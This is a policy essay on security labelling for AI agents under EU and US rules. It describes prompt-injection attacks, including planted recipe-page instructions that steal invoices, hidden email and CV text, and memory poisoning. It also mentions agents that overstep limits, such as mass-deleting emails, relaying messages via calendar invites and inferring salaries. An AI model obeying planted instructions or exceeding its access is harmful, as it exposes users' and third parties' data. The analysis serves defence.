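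Only the end date has to be available at the time of purchase. The rest must accompany the product, on paper or electronically, so the consultant may not see the warning about incoming mail until after paying for the assistant. The Act also sets no common format, so a buyer comparing four assistants could have to search four manuals that are each organized differently. A label would add the most by presenting this information before the sale and in a fixed order.

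Under Article 30 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may set technical specifications for labels, pictograms and other marks about product security and support periods. A pictogram for a special cybersecurity risk may also follow the CE marking. The Commission could in principle use these powers to create a fact panel for agents without a new law, at least for the agents the Act covers.

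A single member state would have more difficulty requiring a label, because countries cannot add their own cybersecurity requirements as a condition of sale for matters the Act harmonises. A French or Dutch law making an agent label compulsory would probably conflict with this rule. A voluntary label like Germany's or Finland's should be easier to defend. The Act also expressly allows buyers, including public bodies, to set stricter requirements for what they buy.

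### Reporting attacks

A seller must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product, meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. The report goes to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform. The seller must also report severe incidents, such as those that damage the product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential.

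Suppose criminals plant instructions in recipe pages to steal invoices from users of the example assistant. Once the seller has investigated the complaints and is reasonably certain that the attack is real, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If the seller argued that susceptibility to planted instructions is a property of language models and not a vulnerability in its product, it would probably still have to report the thefts as a severe incident, with a final report due a month after the fuller notification.

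These duties cover products sold before December 2027, and they continue after support ends. If the weakness is in another company's model, the seller has to report it only when attackers have exploited it in the seller's own product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A demonstration by researchers does not trigger the duty to report, because the researchers are not malicious, so Brave's findings about Comet would not have required a report on their own.

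The deadlines may be awkward to enforce because the platform opened on 11 September without recording when a seller became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. Sellers have to prove that date from their own records.

Authorities will learn more from the reports about attacks on agents than future buyers will. Sellers must inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. But the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that this need not mean telling the public, since technical details could help other attackers. That is a fair reason to delay publishing the details of an attack, but a weaker reason for never disclosing that it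 occurred. A label could still require a dated entry for each past incident once the seller has fixed the flaw.

### Three agents and where they run

The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to follow it. For software, the main test is whether the user obtains the program and runs it on their own side. Software that runs elsewhere and is "merely accessed by the user" (guidance quoted by Lewis Silkin) is not a product with digital elements on that basis alone.

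Three kinds of agent come out differently:

| | Installed assistant | Browser with a built-in agent | Agent used only through a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs on the user's device | The scaffold | The browser | Nothing beyond an ordinary web page |
| Does the Act cover it? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Category | Ordinary product | Important product, class I | None |
| Who assesses it | The seller | The seller if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body | Nobody under this Act |

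The consultant's assistant is covered because its scaffold is installed on the laptop. Its model runs on the seller's servers, so whether the model counts as part of the product depends on the Act's test for remote data processing. Remote processing is part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the seller either designed and developed the processing software or had it developed under its own responsibility.

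The assistant can do nothing without a model, so the model easily meets the condition about functions. The condition about who developed the software is less straightforward. If the seller built the model and the software that serves it, the hosted software meets both conditions and falls under the Act with the scaffold. If the seller pays another company for access to a standard model, that model is probably outside the product. In the Commission's draft, "under the responsibility of the manufacturer" means that the software is made to the manufacturer's specification and owned by the manufacturer, which excludes a service that the supplier licenses to any customer. Most developers in the AI Agent Index build on other companies' models, so the part of the agent that an attacker manipulates will often be legally outside the product.

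The European Commission's draft would still have the seller treat such a service like a bought-in component, check the supplier, and protect against the remaining risks in the product itself. One example in the draft is a banking app with a customer-support chat that another company runs. The bank should isolate the chat from its core banking features, control the flow of data between them, and validate the content that comes back. These containment measures would suit a bought-in language model just as well.

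The web-only agent is the difficult case. A rival to the consultant's assistant might run on a computer in the seller's data centre. The consultant would type a request into a web page, and the remote computer would read the mail and browse the web. This agent would hold the same mailbox token and be vulnerable to the same recipe page. But the consultant would have installed nothing, so the service is probably not a product with digital elements. In that case, the Act would not require its seller to provide Annex II information, set a support period or report vulnerabilities.

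If the seller also releases a phone app for the same agent, the app is a product because users download and install it. The law then also covers the remote computer's software as remote data processing, because the seller developed it and it performs one of the app's functions. This is so even though the agent's access to the mailbox hasn't changed. Addleshaw Goddard reports that browser extensions supplied for local installation are covered, but ordinary websites and progressive web apps (websites that behave somewhat like apps) are not, unless they support the functions of a product.

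How far the Act would reach into the seller's data centre is less clear. The draft includes in the product the programming interface that a banking app connects to, but not the bank's ledger behind it. It also includes the software of a remote service that receives camera images from an industrial robot, calculates where a part is and sends back commands. In both examples, the physical servers are outside the product. The remote half of an agent resembles the robot's service more than the ledger, because it does the work the user asked for.

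An agent label should cover any product that acts through a user's accounts or tools, including one that exists only as a web page. Much of the danger comes from the accounts an agent can use, and those are the same wherever it runs. If web-only products were exempt, a seller could avoid the label by withdrawing its app. Treating installed and remote software differently is more reasonable for other products. A user with an old version of an installed program is exposed until they update it, while the operator of a web service can fix it for every customer at once, so an end date for security updates matters more for installed software. Larger cloud providers also have security duties under another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, though these cover how providers manage their own risks and do not require them to give customers the information in Annex II.

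### Why an agent browser faces a stricter assessment

The Act requires stricter assessment for certain "important" products, which it divides into two classes. Browsers are in class I, the less strict one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which describes each category, expressly includes browsers "with AI agent integration". Comet and its competitors therefore count as important products.

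The seller of a class I product can assess it alone only if it fully applies certain recognised standards, specifications or certification schemes. These include harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal as a way to show compliance. Otherwise the seller must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for this. The notified body can examine the product's design and samples of its critical parts, or approve and monitor the company's whole quality system. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not cited any harmonised standard for the Act. If that is still so in December 2027, and no recognised specification or certification scheme is available either, every agent browser newly placed on the EU market will need an outside assessment.

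A product's core functionality determines its category. The European Commission gives the example of a news app with an embedded browser, which remains an ordinary product. The consultant's assistant also contains a browsing tool, but its core function is to carry out office tasks, so its seller can probably assess it without an outside assessor. The same reasoning applies to its container. Software that runs containers is a class II product when sold by itself and always needs an outside assessment or a certificate, but an assistant does not become a class II product by relying on that software.

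So two agents with the same powers could get very different scrutiny. Comet and the consultant's assistant both read hostile pages and act in logged-in accounts, yet only Comet is likely to need assessment by a notified body. An agent sold as an extension for someone else's browser would probably avoid that assessment too, because the extension's core function is not that of a browser. Classifying products by core function gives companies certainty and avoids assessing every app that displays a web page. But agents are general-purpose, and their core function is a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

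Some assistants might also fall under "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", another class I category. The Commission's description covers standalone assistants that take requests in natural language and then provide access to other services or control devices in residential settings. That wording could include an office assistant used by someone working from home. The heading suggests that the category is for assistants like those in smart speakers, so an office assistant probably falls outside it, but this is less certain for a product that books plumbers and also controls the heating.

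### Can a product open to prompt injection be sold?

Annex I requires that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Every current agent that reads outside content is vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree, and its seller knows this. On a strict reading, the requirement makes such agents unlawful to sell in the EU from December 2027.

The definitions support the strict reading. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and "susceptibility" describes a model's response to planted instructions well. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operational conditions. The Trail of Bits audit of Comet suggests that such attacks are more than theoretical. The Commission's draft treats a vulnerability as known if, among other things, the seller found it in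 internal testing or reliable media prominently reported it. A seller that publishes an attack success rate above zero has more or less documented that it knows of a vulnerability. Avoiding tests would not protect a seller either, because the media have reported on prompt injection for years.

The risk-based reading starts from the requirement's introductory words, under which it applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and where applicable. The Commission's draft calls it a risk-based obligation. The seller has to weigh how severe a vulnerability is, how easily someone could exploit it and what harm would follow, then decide whether the product can be sold securely or needs a fix first. The final guidance also accepts that companies cannot eliminate all cybersecurity risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

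The risk-based reading seems more likely to prevail. The introductory words support it, and so does the Commission's classification, which names browsers with AI agents as a category for stricter assessment. That would be odd if no such browser could lawfully be sold. But no court has ruled on the question, and the guidance would not bind one.

According to Orrick's summary of the final guidance, the remaining risk must be low enough to meet the essential requirements, whatever the seller's appetite for risk, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the seller may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

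The consultant's assistant could be sold in three versions. The first can email anyone, and its seller relies on training the model to ignore planted instructions. The seller knows that this training sometimes fails and that a failure could send a client's documents to a stranger, so the risk assessment would be difficult to defend. In the second, the mail system enforces a rule that the assistant can write only to addresses the consultant has already approved. The model can still be misled, but a successful attack cannot email the invoice to a new address. The browser would need its own limits. The third version cannot send email at all. On the risk-based reading, the second and third versions have a much better chance of complying, although the model is equally easy to mislead in all three. Asking the user to confirm each message would be a weaker defence than the mail rule, because Anthropic's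 users readily approved permission prompts.

A specific, repairable flaw, such as the one Brave found in Comet's handling of page text, differs from the general weakness. A seller that has confirmed a report of such a flaw would struggle to justify launching a product that still contains it. If the report arrives after launch, it does not make earlier sales unlawful, because the requirement applies when a product is placed on the market. The seller must then fix the flaw under the rules on vulnerability handling.

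Buyers will not normally see how a seller reached its decision, because the risk assessment goes into technical documentation that the seller keeps for the authorities. Two sellers could accept very different levels of risk and both add the CE marking. A label could show the difference without publishing the whole assessment if it required each seller to state what an attacker could still read, change or send through a successful prompt injection.

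### Overlap with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own cybersecurity rule, in Article 15, but it applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. A general assistant is not high-risk merely because it is an agent, but if the seller adapts it to screen job applicants, that use is on the Act's high-risk list.

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to naming the problem than the Cyber Resilience Act does, since it covers inputs designed to make a model err, such as a CV with hidden text telling the agent to rank its author first. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act spares companies from proving the same thing twice. If the recruitment assistant meets the essential requirements in Annex I, and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires, the law treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rule. The seller must still satisfy the AI Act's separate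 requirements on accuracy and robustness.

The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. But when an important product needs an outside assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act and could be self-assessed under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements. The seller of an agent browser therefore can't avoid a notified body by marketing the browser for recruitment.

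The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply to systems in the listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027, nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. From 2 August 2028, they will also apply to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

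A web-only recruitment agent would have to meet Article 15 directly, since the AI Act applies whether or not the user installs anything. Neither law requires an ordinary web-only assistant to come with the security information in Annex II. The Commission has indicated that it may publish guidance on how the two laws interact, which could help sellers with the assessments but would not extend either law to that assistant.

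### What the United States has instead

The United States has no general federal law that requires software sellers to give buyers this kind of security information. Neither the Cyber Trust Mark nor NIST's criteria for labelling software fills this gap for agents. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about security, but this does not generally oblige a seller to publish a list of what its agent can access.

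For now, American buyers may benefit most from the European law. A US company that sells an installed agent in the EU will have to write the Annex II information for its European customers by December 2027, and it could publish the same pages in the US at very little cost.

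## Choosing the claims every label must make

The Cyber Resilience Act will require sellers to describe their products' security properties, but it lets each seller decide which properties to describe. Most will presumably pick the flattering ones. With a label, every seller answers the same questions, so the scheme's designers have to choose them. The Carnegie Mellon researchers relied on experts to choose and ended up with 47 attributes, so the designers of an agent label need some criteria for excluding questions.

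### Five tests

Five tests help to sort the candidates:

1. The claim bears on the purchase. Some sensible buyers would choose another product if the answer were different.
2. An outsider can check it. A competent person with an ordinary copy of the product could catch a false answer without the seller's help.
3. It means the same across products. Two honest sellers with identical products would give the same answer.
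4. It stays true, or the seller updates it when the product changes.
5. It helps buyers more than attackers.

The second test follows from the lemons problem, since a careless seller can make a claim that nobody can check as easily as a careful one can. The fifth rules out fewer claims than sellers may suggest. An attacker can learn whether the consultant's assistant sends email by buying a copy, so keeping quiet about it protects nobody. The test does rule out the exact text of an attack that still works, because publishing it would save later attackers the trouble of finding it and a shopper has no use for it.

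A claim that passes all five tests belongs on the panel that buyers see. If few buyers would act on a claim but reviewers or a company's security staff would use it, it can go on a technical sheet one click away. A claim that would mostly help attackers should go only to regulators.

If outsiders can't check a claim, or different sellers would interpret it in different ways, it usually needs a narrower question. For example, "How well does the agent resist prompt injection?" has no agreed meaning, so a better question is "Has anyone outside the company attacked this version, and when?", which sellers can answer plainly. The drawback is that buyers mainly want to know whether the agent is safe, and the checkable questions are all poor substitutes for that one.

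### Eleven fields

Each acceptable entry in this table describes a different imaginary product. The empty entries fill the space without ruling anything out.

| Field | Acceptable entry | Empty entry | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default permissions and credentials | Reads one shared calendar through its own login, which expires after 8 hours | "Secure access to your apps" | Panel; full tool list on the sheet |
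| Sources of untrusted content | Incoming email and shared documents; no open web | "Works with trusted sources" | Panel; each connected service on the sheet |
| Actions needing human approval | Every payment; the scaffold waits for the user | "You stay in control" | Panel; exact triggers on the sheet |
| What enforces each limit | Recipients: mail server. Websites: model only | "Multi-layered guardrails" | Panel; configuration on the sheet; detection rules to regulators |
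| Data retention and memory | Seller deletes conversations after 30 days; memory is off by default | "We keep data only as long as necessary" | Panel; types of data on the sheet |
| Logs | User can read every tool call for 90 days; the agent cannot edit the record | "Full visibility" | Panel; format on the sheet |
| Stop and undo | Stops before the next action; restores files for 30 days; cannot recall messages | "Cancel anytime" | Panel; steps for revoking access on the sheet |
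| Support period | Security updates until June 2032 | "Regular updates" | Panel |
| Vulnerability contact | Public form; accepts prompt injection reports; replies within 7 days | "Contact customer service" | Sheet |
| Past incidents | Two since launch, the latest in March 2026; both fixed | "We take security seriously" | Panel; accounts of fixed flaws on the sheet; unfixed flaws to regulators |
| Test results | Outside firm attacked version 3.1 in May 2026 with email and browser on | "Rigorously tested" | Panel; methods and results on the sheet; working attacks to regulators |

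Much of the evidence for and against these fields comes from responses to NIST's January 2026 request for information. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute survey of those responses, counts more than 80 substantive comments from AI companies, security firms, trade associations and researchers.

### What the agent can reach and do

The permissions entry must cover credentials as well as tools. An agent that "reads email" may hold a token for one folder or for the whole mailbox, and the token may last an hour or indefinitely. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation, Mallah (2026) observes that agents commonly acquire broad credentials that never expire and stay valid even if the agent starts behaving strangely. An outsider can often check this entry easily, because many mail providers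 show users which programs have access and to what.

If a label describes only default settings, a seller could make an agent look safer by shipping it with everything switched off, then using the first screen to invite the user to switch everything on. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily configure, and also recorded the defaults. A panel for shoppers should describe the defaults, because many people never change them, but it should also mark every entry where changing a setting would let the agent do more.

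Untrusted content is dangerous mainly when an agent also has certain other capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, lists three capabilities that together make theft of private data much more likely: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed rule is never to give an agent all three at once. A buyer can check for the combination by reading the first two entries of the panel together.

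The entry should list every source that someone other than the user or the seller can write to, even if the seller has vetted it and it has caused no problems so far. Anthropic (2026) points out in its response to NIST that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what the tool returns after the agent's developer has approved it, and that the agent has no way to tell.

Users give frequent prompts less attention, so a longer list of actions that require approval is not necessarily better. According to Anthropic, experienced users of its coding agent approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. The panel should list the few kinds of action that always require the user's approval and leave buyers to judge whether those are the right ones.

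The label should also show what triggers the wait for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies, recommends that designers or operators decide which actions need approval and never leave that decision to the agent. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argue that an agent may judge badly when to ask. If it carries out 50 actions and presents only three for approval, its user has only an illusion of oversight.

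The entry on enforcement, more than any other entry, needs a small set of permitted answers. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, such as a network rule that blocks an address every time, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that usually recognises an attack. Four answers would cover most cases: a fixed rule outside the model, a filter that catches some attempts, the model's own training or instructions, and no limit.

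Each answer must also name what it limits. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that fixes its plan in advance: read Bob's email, write a reply, and send the reply to Bob. An attacker hides instructions in the email to send the reply to another address and include the user's calendar. The attacker can't change the plan, but the agent still has to get Bob's address from the email, and it picks up the attacker's address instead. A further check in ordinary code can block the message if the address isn't on an approved contact list. Without that check, a seller could truthfully claim that no email can alter the agent's plan, even though the calendar would still go to the attacker. "Recipients: mail server rule" is a better entry because it names what the rule controls.

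### What remains after the agent has acted

Retention and memory share a field but raise different problems. Retention covers the data the seller keeps on its servers. It matters to anyone who handles clients' confidential data, but it fails the second test because an outsider can't check whether the seller has deleted anything. It still belongs on the panel, marked as the seller's own statement, because a written promise gives a customer or regulator something to enforce.

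The panel also should not rank a shorter data retention period as better. Hayum and colleagues note that some business customers treat zero retention as a selling point, but that investigators need some record to learn from an attack. They suggest exploring voluntary guidelines for a minimum period, perhaps 30 days, that would cover data about the agent's behaviour but not the content of its work.

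An assistant's memory affects security as well as privacy. If an attacker uses a document to plant a false note in the assistant's file about clients, the assistant may act on the note weeks later. Anthropic warns that by then the defences that scan incoming content have already cleared the document, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted information. The entry should show whether memory lasts between sessions and whether the user can read and delete it.

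A log passes the tests if the user can open it, because anyone can give the agent a few tasks and check whether they appear in the log. Mallah reports that consumer agents largely lack logs that users can read and that reveal tampering, though nothing technical prevents them. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions in 10 of their 30 products. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

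The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise denying agents write access to logs. They also describe a hijacked procurement agent whose log entries look legitimate because it acted under a trusted identity. Similarly, an email that the assistant sends with the consultant's token appears in the sent folder as the consultant's own, so a useful log has to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

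A label should state separately whether users can stop the agent and whether they can undo what it has done. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the customer could only stop all agents at once. Stopping an agent also may not cancel its credentials, so Mallah wants users to be able to end an agent, revoke its access and review its actions in one place.

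Whether an action can be undone depends on the action. The assistant can restore an old version of a spreadsheet if the scaffold saved one, but nobody can recall a sent message or a settled payment. A label with only a "yes" under "undo" would therefore mislead people about the actions they would most want to reverse.

### The seller's promises and record

The support period passes every test, and sellers of connected devices in the UK already have to publish one. The vulnerability contact fails the first test, since hardly anyone would choose an assistant based on how to report a flaw in it. It goes on the technical sheet, where a researcher who has found a flaw would look. The entry should show whether the seller accepts reports of prompt injection, which some sellers may not treat as a vulnerability.

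Past incidents matter to buyers, but sellers could count them very differently. Anthropic notes that NIST's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that occur "without lawful authority", and argues that this misses failures specific to agents. In two of its examples, nobody breaks in and the agent uses only the access it has. In the first, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user meant only the emails that met both conditions. In the second, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation.

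A label could count any confirmed case in which the agent read, changed or sent something its user had not intended it to, and the user lost data or money or couldn't reverse the result. This would include the deleted emails if they couldn't be recovered, whether or not an attacker was involved. Some cases would remain arguable, such as one Anthropic also describes, in which an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it was allowed to read.

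Even with a common definition, a low incident count is weak evidence of safety. Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields only for Claude Code, which was also one of eight products with a known incident or reported security concern. Popular products attract more researchers, and a seller that investigates complaints will confirm more of them. Mallah adds that companies have an ongoing incentive not to report, and concludes that reporting has to be mandatory. The panel should give the launch date next to the count, so that "none" from a two-week-old product doesn't look like a clean record.

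Test results do not yet meet the third criterion. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter an evaluation's outcome. For now, the panel should show who attacked the product in testing, when, in which version and with which tools switched on. The figures can go on the technical sheet until tests are consistent enough to compare them.

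### The panel for the example assistant

To complete the panel for the consultant's assistant, suppose that it asks before making purchases, but only when the model recognises a purchase. Suppose also that the seller keeps conversations for 30 days, and that its own staff have tested the product by attacking it but it has never hired outsiders to do so.

The assistant also has a "browse signed out" setting, which makes the scaffold open a fresh browser with none of the consultant's logged-in sessions. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that some developers already offer a similar mode.

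| Entry | As sold (version 4.2, 1 December 2026) | With "browse signed out" on |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads and sends from the whole mailbox; uses any open browser session; edits one project folder | Browser sessions removed; mailbox and folder unchanged |
| Content from strangers | Incoming email; any web page | No change |
| Waits for approval | Purchases, if the model recognises them | No change |
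| What enforces each limit | Programs: container. Email recipients: no limit. Websites: no limit | Adds: signed-in accounts: separate browser |
| Data kept | Seller: 30 days (seller's statement). Memory: until the user deletes it | No change |
| Log | User can read it; separates the agent's actions from the user's | No change |
| Stop and undo | Stops before the next action; can restore files, but not sent email | No change |
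| Security updates | Until December 2031 | No change |
| Incidents | None confirmed since launch in March 2026 | No change |
| Attack tests | Seller only, November 2026; no outside test | Seller's test did not cover this setting |

The switch changes three of the ten entries. A hostile web page can no longer use the consultant's bank session. But the assistant still reads the whole mailbox, reads messages and pages from strangers, and can write to anyone, so it keeps all three of the Frontier Model Forum's dangerous capabilities. The planted request for an invoice would still work.

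The last row is easy to overlook. A test result applies to the settings tested, so a seller that tests the tightest configuration and ships a looser one hasn't tested what its customers receive. In this case the customer has tightened the settings, so the old result is probably somewhat pessimistic. If the change had added a tool, the result would provide little information about the risk from that tool.

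### How the list compares with existing advice

In NIST's official summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that existing security principles still apply but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam list the most frequent requests, which include narrow permissions, enforcement outside the model, monitoring with rollback, human oversight that increases with the stakes, and standardised evaluation. Most of the panel's entries on what an agent can do correspond to one of the listed requests.

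The ten factors that Hayum and colleagues use to describe an agent's security profile are even closer to the eleven fields. Input channels, memory, permitted actions, isolation, reversibility, logging and human checkpoints all have a matching field. The other three factors are monitoring of the agent's visible reasoning, protection of its plan and protection of the data passing between its steps. These suit the technical sheet, since few shoppers could compare them. Hayum and colleagues also advise evaluating the factors together because a weakness in one can undo a strength in another, which is another reason not to average them into a grade.

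This advice falls furthest short of what a label needs on the period after the sale. Neither the joint guidance nor the responses from Mallah and Anthropic recommend giving an end date for security updates. Most of this material is for organisations that build or run agents, which can rewrite a contract or replace a component. A consultant with a subscription can't do either, so the label's requirements for a support period and a vulnerability contact have to come from the rules for connected devices.

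NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, raises the question of how organisations might identify the agents in their systems and what metadata that requires. This suggests that the credentials field should also tell buyers whether the agent acts under its own login or the user's. An agent with its own login leaves a clearer record of its actions, and its owner can cut it off without changing a personal password.

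The identity project may take some time to produce anything a label can use. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NIST was still publishing design principles in October (Booth 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). The project also doesn't aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It will therefore help a company keep track of its own agents before it helps a website decide whether to trust an outside agent.

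### Requiring answers without requiring designs

Several parties to the NIST consultation would object to the word "mandatory". Anthropic argues that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. Its evidence about approvals supports the point. Experienced users turned out to rely less on permission requests and to interrupt more, so a rule that assumed the opposite would have forced every seller to build for "users who do not exist". CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, likewise warns that blanket rules could hold back useful agents without improving security much.

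Anthropic sells agents and would have to obey any such rules, so it has a stake in the outcome. But the filings give some support to the warning. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several companies are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the basis for a standard, and that the winner would gain a lasting advantage over firms that had to adapt. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wants NIST to favour virtual machines over containers, for a sound technical reason. But if NIST made that a rule, the consultant's assistant would have to replace its container with a virtual machine and could still email anyone.

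On the other side, Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in the Index that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Mallah wants considerably more:

- mandatory disclosure of an agent's components;
- mandatory incident reports above a certain scale;
- permissions that expire by default;
- human authorisation for irreversible actions;
- risk assessment by people with no commercial interest in the product.

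The two camps disagree less about what information to require than about what designs to require. Anthropic wants shared measurements that make security improvements "legible and comparable", and would accept measurement expectations in regulation where appropriate, but it opposes mandated designs. Component lists and incident reports count as information, unlike expiring permissions and compulsory authorisation, which are designs.

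They do disagree about whether companies will supply that information unprompted. Anthropic considers market incentives broadly aligned with security, because large customers demand guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work. The Index's findings on public information don't support this, since business platforms had the largest share of empty safety entries. Large customers may get answers privately, under contract, but then the incentive doesn't help the consultant.

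Requiring sellers to disclose their agents' security, but not to adopt a particular design, addresses most of Anthropic's warning. A seller whose agent has no sandbox, no approvals and no limit on recipients could fill in every line of the panel truthfully and keep selling. One of Anthropic's arguments also favours making the answers compulsory. Anthropic fears that if websites block or charge agents that identify themselves, developers will have a reason to hide what their agents are. A voluntary label would also give sellers a reason to hide information, because a seller that admits "no outside test" looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

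Some of the warning still applies, because a list of questions contains assumptions about design. Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode in which the agent studies a task without changing anything, then presents a plan for the user to accept. If the approval entry allowed only a list of single actions, the maker of a product that relied on plan review might have to answer "none", even though the user sees everything important in advance. "The whole plan" should be a permitted answer, and so should "other", with an explanation on the technical sheet. Whoever runs the scheme should also review the questions on a fixed schedule.

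Sellers will redesign products to look good on the panel, which is partly its purpose. This becomes a problem if a seller can improve an entry without improving the product, for example by adding approval requests that nobody reads. The entries on enforcement and access are harder to exploit, because the easiest way to improve them is to limit what the agent can do.

Disclosure rules can also later become rules about what developers must do. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect any standard that NIST publishes to be used to judge developers in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance, even if it is officially voluntary. A small developer whose label reads "no outside test" could then lose its insurance. Only one filer, a trade association of app developers, warned that guidance written for the largest companies could shut out small ones. Stating an agent's permissions costs little for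 a developer of any size because the developer already knows them, but an outside attack test may be expensive. "Not tested" therefore has to remain a lawful answer, at least at first.

Disclosure helps people least when they never see the label. The consultant's clients didn't choose the assistant, but a stranger may end up with their invoices. Protecting them requires some minimum rules, and Anthropic's objection is much weaker against rules that specify a result and leave the method open. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to reduce the impact of an incident is one such rule. A seller could meet it with a contact list, a token with narrower permissions or a design nobody has thought of yet.

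## Listing the agent's components: the software bill of materials

Every agent's security depends partly on code its seller did not write. The consultant's assistant might open invoices with another company's tool, which might contain a free library for reading PDFs. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists such components. Few consumers see one, and most could do little with it. A label scheme still has to decide how much of the list to show, because a flaw in a third-party component can defeat the limits the panel describes.

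### What the list records and how people use it

An SBOM entry identifies a component by name, version and producer, and shows which other components it depends on. When someone discovers a flaw in version 1.8 of a PDF library, a seller with good SBOMs can search them for that name and version instead of asking every engineering team.

A match doesn't prove that the product is vulnerable. The product may not use the faulty part of the library, or an attacker may have no way to reach that part. The seller has to investigate and publish its conclusion, preferably in a format that customers' security software can read. In one such format, Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), the seller marks each product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status lets customers skip an emergency update they don't need.

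The US government first set minimum contents for an SBOM in 2021. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced them on 29 July. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the revision with agencies from thirteen other countries. Eight of the document's 17 data fields describe each component, including its licence and a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, when and with which tool.

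The 2021 minimum covered only top-level dependencies, the components a product uses directly. The new one also covers the components inside those components, however deep they go. If an entry is missing, the list's author should now state whether the information is unknown or withheld. Sellers should similarly have to write "not tested" on an agent label instead of leaving a blank.

The two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. CycloneDX added entries for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. These additions mainly cover models and training data, not what an agent may do with its tools.

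### A duty to keep the list, but not to publish it

The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires the seller of a covered product to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The list must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*. The US minimum was roughly the same depth until recently.

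A market authority that needs the list to check compliance can obtain it through a reasoned request. A seller that chooses to share the list with users must tell them where to find it. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council name purchasers among those who benefit from an SBOM, but add that manufacturers should not have to make it public, so the consultant might never see the SBOM for a product they own.

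Even so, the Act seems to be changing what companies do. ENISA surveyed organisations at the end of 2025 and found that the Act was accelerating investment in SBOMs, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries*. Gaps in data quality, skills and completeness remained.

### What an ordinary SBOM misses in an agent

An ordinary SBOM lists packages of code, and much of what determines an agent's behaviour isn't in a package.

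The assistant's model runs on a server, so a program that scans the scaffold may find only the model's name in a settings file. The supplier can change the model without changing that name. Customers of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can't detect the change with a hash, as they could with ordinary software, because they don't receive the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests a certificate in which the supplier ties the model's identity to a particular version of its service. This would help, but customers would still depend on the supplier's honesty.

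The same survey would record a hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. A reviewer could tell from the hash that the instructions had changed and test the product again, though the hash wouldn't reveal the instructions themselves.

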